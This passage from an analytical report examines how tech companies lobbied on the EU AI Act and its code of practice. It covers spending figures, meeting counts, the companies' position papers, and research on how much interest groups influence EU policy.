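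The league tables include a check that the 2021 method lacks. The groups removed 12 entries in 2025 and 16 in 2026 because spending of €1 million or more seemed implausible for those organisations. Those removed in 2025 included the lift maker KONE and the FIWARE Foundation, which promotes open-source software. A software body like FIWARE could easily appear in a digital industry total too, where one mistaken entry of €1 million would add as much as about five average organisations.

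### Does tech outspend pharmaceuticals, finance and cars?

Press reports on the 2025 study differ on how tech's spending compares with that of other industries. 9to5Mac writes that tech giants spend more than the pharmaceutical and car industries combined. According to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, the ten biggest tech companies "together" outspend the top ten in pharmaceuticals, finance and cars. Marinescu reports that they spend three times as much as their counterparts in any one of those sectors.

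MINCOM quotes a passage from the study that compares the ten biggest spenders in each industry. The top ten in digital spend three times as much as the top ten in pharmaceuticals, finance and cars, and twice as much as the top ten in energy. It is slightly unclear whether "three times" refers to each of the three sectors or to all of them together.

Marinescu's reading is almost certainly right. A third of €49 million is about €16 million, or €1.6 million per company, which is plausible for the ten biggest drug companies or banks. If the €16 million covered all three sectors, thirty of Europe's largest corporate lobbyists would average only about €540,000 each.

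On that reading, 9to5Mac's version also holds, since two sectors at €16 million each come to much less than €49 million. Digital Watch's version is true of each sector separately, but the three combined would spend about as much as the ten digital companies.

The comparison depends heavily on looking at only ten names per industry. In the 2026 league table, which includes every company and association above €1 million, tech's €73 million is only 9% more than finance's €66.75 million. Banks and investment firms probably do more of their lobbying through associations, such as the Association for Financial Markets in Europe and the European Banking Federation, and have smaller budgets of their own. The biggest individual corporate lobbyists in Brussels are mostly tech companies, but the evidence that tech as a whole spends far more on lobbying than every other sector is much weaker.

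### The industry's reply

The replies on record are to later publications by the two groups, not to the spending totals. In early 2026 the Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and several trade associations to respond to claims about their lobbying on EU digital law, as it explains in *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

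DigitalEurope (2026) replied that Corporate Europe Observatory was wrong to keep describing it as representing "only or primarily 'Big Tech'". Its members are 43 national associations and 120 companies, and it says large technology companies are a small part of that membership.

This objection doesn't affect the €151 million, because DigitalEurope belongs in a digital industry total whoever its members are. It matters more for the 2021 study's claim that associations "lobbying on behalf of Big Tech" have a larger combined budget than the smallest 75% of digital companies. If DigitalEurope also represents hundreds of smaller firms through its national associations, only part of its budget should count as Big Tech's. But that part can't be worked out by counting members, since a few large companies may pay more of the fees and do more of the work than their numbers suggest.

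## What did "The lobbying ghost in the machine" and later reports find about the AI Act?

The spending totals cover lobbying on every subject, so they are of little use for studying lobbying on any one law. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) looked at the AI Act alone, while the EU institutions were still negotiating it. Camille Schyns wrote the report for Corporate Europe Observatory, without LobbyControl. It drew on documents that the Commission and the Council released on request, about a dozen interviews with Brussels insiders and experts, and the meetings that members of the Parliament had published. It did not use declared spending.

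Schyns concluded that large American technology companies had weakened the draft, above all on general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory reached much the same conclusion in November 2023, March 2024 and April 2025. The documents behind these reports are good evidence of what the companies asked for, but weaker evidence that those requests changed the law.

### 1,012 meetings about AI

By mid-January 2023, MEPs had published 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 different lobbyists:

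| Type of lobbyist | Meetings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 391 | 39% |
| Trade associations | 174 | 17% |
| Public bodies | 154 | 15% |
| Civil society | 130 | 13% |
| Academics and think tanks | 127 | 13% |
| Unknown | 36 | 4% |

Companies and trade associations had 56% of the meetings, and civil society and academics had about a quarter. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the consumer group BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. Meta had 10. Google, Microsoft and Meta together had only 5% of the meetings. Most of the industry's meetings were with hundreds of other organisations, which did not all want the same thing.

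Schyns counted a meeting if its title or "related" field mentioned AI, in any language, or the Parliament's special committee on AI. This rule also includes meetings about research funding or AI in hospitals and, like the 2025 count, misses meetings with vague titles.

The larger problem, as Schyns acknowledges, is that most MEPs still did not have to report their meetings. Some of those who did have to report them did so only after Schyns contacted them, and two, from the far-right Identity and Democracy group, never reported any. Assistants did not have to report meetings either, although one told Schyns that successful lobbyists often prefer to meet assistants, who do the drafting.

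These gaps may make industry's share look smaller than it was. The centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group accounted for 61% of the industry meetings, while the Greens and the Left accounted for nearly half of those with civil society. If the Greens and the Left published their meetings more consistently than the other groups, the count overstates civil society's access.

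### Who should carry the duties?

Suppose a recruitment agency uses another company's language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so somebody has to check the data for bias, document the system and manage its risks. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI, which left these duties with the agency. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed giving some of the duties to the company that made the model.

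In a paper it sent to the Commission in July 2022, Google argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that their makers would find some of the requirements "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft went further that autumn, telling the Czech presidency of the Council in an open letter that it saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI. It argued that nobody can meet the high-risk requirements for a tool without knowing its purpose.

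The companies have a point, since a model's maker can't foresee every use. But the recruitment agency can't inspect the model's training data, so it may be unable to do some of the checks if it has all the duties.

Smaller companies disagreed about this. BSA, a software lobby group that Microsoft created, organised a letter against the proposed rules. The European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign, and that it had advised them not to. Allied for Startups signed the letter. Its sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, though it says it forms its positions with its member associations. The US government made similar objections in an informal paper to the Czech presidency.

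Google and Meta did not respond to Schyns, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" a request for comment.

In December 2022 the governments agreed to let the Commission settle the detailed rules on general-purpose AI later. Schyns writes that the lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect", but adds that the Council's secrecy makes it hard to establish how. The report's summary omits this caution and states that the companies reduced safety obligations.

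### Testing the forecast

The adopted AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI, although Schyns had thought strict obligations for it were "highly unlikely" to come out of the final negotiations and had expected the institutions to postpone the question. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for makers of "foundation models", large models that other companies can build on. Under the adopted Act, makers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training used more than a set amount of computing power, the maker must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*.

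The duties go well beyond the Commission's 2021 proposal, which contained none, but fall short of what the Parliament wanted in June 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that negotiators had deleted most of the Parliament's binding obligations, including checks on fundamental rights. A legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) was also critical, arguing that the Act should have required safety testing and safeguards for all foundation models.

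Corporate Europe Observatory exaggerated when it described general-purpose AI as "largely exempted" in a press release. The group believed at the time that only GPT-4 was above the computing threshold, but many newer models have since passed it.

The duties for high-risk systems fall mainly on companies that build or use AI for a particular purpose. The digital omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blame the package largely on technology lobbying, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But the delay means that makers of general-purpose models came under their duties first, the opposite of what Google and Microsoft wanted in 2022.

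So the forecast was wrong about the delay and, at best, partly right about the strictness.

### "Byte by byte"

In November 2023, during the closed final negotiations known as trilogues, Corporate Europe Observatory published a second count. *Byte by byte* found that 66% of MEPs' meetings on AI that year (185 of 277) had been with companies and trade associations. For senior Commission officials, the share was 86% (84 of 97). Twelve of the other Commission meetings were with civil society and one was with academics.

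Corporate Europe Observatory's press release describes the MEP figure as covering meetings "on the AI Act", although the count again included any meeting on AI. The Commission figure also fell, to 78% for the whole of 2023, which is still heavily weighted towards industry. If the group used the same method both times, at least ten of the meetings it added must have been with someone other than industry.

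MEPs reported 67 meetings in March 2023, more than in any other month. The two lead MEPs had just proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. By June the Parliament had replaced this proposal with separate duties for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that the lobbying worked, but conservative MEPs such as Axel Voss also opposed the high-risk label, and the Parliament still adopted duties that the Commission had not proposed.

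The companies' papers are more informative than the counts. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with each institution's wording beside Meta's suggested text. Microsoft argued in a paper dated 13 October 2023 that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models. The public learned four days later that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models, so Microsoft had apparently heard about it in advance. This is good evidence of inside access, but companies did not always get what they wanted. Google asked negotiators to reject the special tier, and they adopted a version of it.

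### OpenAI's white paper

The best-documented case from outside the campaign groups is in TIME magazine's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which used documents that the Commission released on request. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that the Act would treat general-purpose AI as high-risk. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself".

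In the white paper, OpenAI also asked lawmakers to scrap an amendment that would have made an AI system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. The text that the Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. An expert at the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption, for AI that merely assists human decisions, also closely matched what OpenAI wanted.

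This is stronger evidence than a meeting count, because the request was specific and came before the change. But Google and Microsoft also opposed the high-risk label, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper mattered. Also, the text that Perrigo calls final was only the Parliament's negotiating position.

OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked it to explain how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely. A Commission source complained to Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like" at the June meeting. Officials evidently wanted more input from the company, so they may have initiated some of the contact themselves.

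### Mistral and the French government

Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Mistral opened a Brussels office in summer 2023, but that its most important audience was in Paris. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and co-founding adviser of Mistral, ran its EU relations. As a minister in 2022, he had said "we need more regulation", but in 2023 he wrote that the planned rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped start an open letter against the rules from 150 European companies. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former government colleagues.

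Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the same argument as Google about responsibility. In a statement quoted by Willison (2023), he compared foundation models to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They also wanted some leeway for companies on sanctions, Agence Europe reported. The December deal gave them only part of what they wanted. It wrote duties for foundation models into law, but in a lighter form than the Parliament had proposed. Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable".

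Some direct testimony suggests that start-ups influenced the French position. Stanislas Polu, founder of the start-up Dust, attended a dinner with President Macron to which Mistral was also invited. Polu later wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. The German start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its argument for regulating uses of AI rather than models became the German government's position.

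But both governments also had their own reasons. They already wanted European competitors to the American companies, so they didn't need much persuading to listen to one. An internal memo from the German economy ministry recommended raising the ministry's profile in AI as early as April 2023, before those 12 meetings.

Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, and Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The timing looks suspicious, but Mistral had plenty of its own reasons to oppose the rules.

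The Brussels records don't include these contacts in Paris and Berlin. Mistral may have influenced the final deal more than companies that had many times as many published meetings with the Commission.

### The code of practice

The Act left many details to the voluntary code of practice. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting it in September 2024, with feedback from some 1,000 participants (Euronews, 2025).

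Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with LobbyControl and published in April 2025, describes two levels of access. Model developers had workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. About 350 other organisations could attend only larger meetings, where they submitted questions beforehand and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, which was true but is little evidence of who had better access.

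The groups also obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk. The third draft did so. It also softened the copyright rules by requiring companies only to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about other people's datasets, instead of doing "due diligence" on them. ANSA (2025) reported that MEPs complained the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law.

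The final code keeps the change on discrimination. It lists four risks that companies must always assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), and discrimination isn't one of them.

Lobbying only partly explains this. The US government was pressing the Commission to weaken the code, and the new Commission had promised to cut regulation anyway. The companies also had unusual bargaining power because the code was voluntary. One civil society participant said the drafters didn't want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Google and Microsoft signed, but Meta, which declares more lobbying spending than either, refused.

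Some participants praised the drafting process for its openness but found it too fast and too technical to follow, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

### Did the lobbying change the rules?

The companies' known requests had mixed results:

| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No section on general-purpose AI | Microsoft, 2022 | Refused |
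| No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose AI | Google and OpenAI, 2022 | Granted |
| No special tier for the most advanced models | Google, 2023 | Refused |
| No copyright disclosure for training data | Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023 | Mostly refused; makers must publish a summary |
| No requirement to involve independent experts in testing | Microsoft, 2023 | Granted in the Act |
| Discrimination as an optional risk | Google and Microsoft, 2025 | Granted |

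This sample includes only papers that campaigners and journalists obtained and chose to highlight, so it isn't representative. Still, it suggests that the companies did not simply dictate the rules.

The granted requests don't prove influence either, because a company can get what it wants without having caused it. Many centre-right MEPs already wanted to regulate uses of AI before any lobbyist suggested it, and they may have met companies because they shared their views. Companies also lobby hardest when they feel threatened, as in March 2023, so the number of meetings can rise as the proposed rules get stricter.

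*Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) compared the positions of more than a thousand lobbyists and other non-state actors with policy results across many EU laws, and found business less successful overall than citizen groups. Business could still protect its interests where there was little conflict or where the Parliament's role was restricted. *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services* (Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen) acknowledges that this finding may miss success that business has earlier, when the Commission decides what to propose.

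In *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, Stevens looked at that earlier stage for 56 policy issues. Citizen groups had more influence than business over what the EU took up, but only when they attracted media attention. Stevens measured influence partly by asking the groups how influential they were, so the result is not conclusive.

Stevens and De Bruycker (2020), in *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media*, found that wealthy groups have more influence on EU policies, but that this advantage disappears on issues with heavy media coverage. The AI Act fits this pattern fairly well. Governments put off the question of general-purpose AI in 2022, when it was little known, and the Parliament proposed binding duties after ChatGPT had made it well known. The code of practice was again a technical matter, and the Parliament had no vote on it. The December 2023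 deal fits less well, because governments weakened the duties when public attention was at its height.

Comparing texts could show more than counting meetings. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023), Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues used language models to match lobbyists' position papers with MEPs' speeches and amendments from 2014 to 2019. They checked the matches against public connections such as retweets. Given one connected lobbyist-MEP pair and one unconnected pair, their best method ranked the connected pair higher about 77% of the time. They stress that a match shows only similar views, and that someone would still have to read the texts in context to judge whether the lobbyist had influenced the MEP. They also left out individual companies, because companies rarely publish position papers. Researchers obtained many of the companies' papers on the AI Act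 only through access-to-documents requests.
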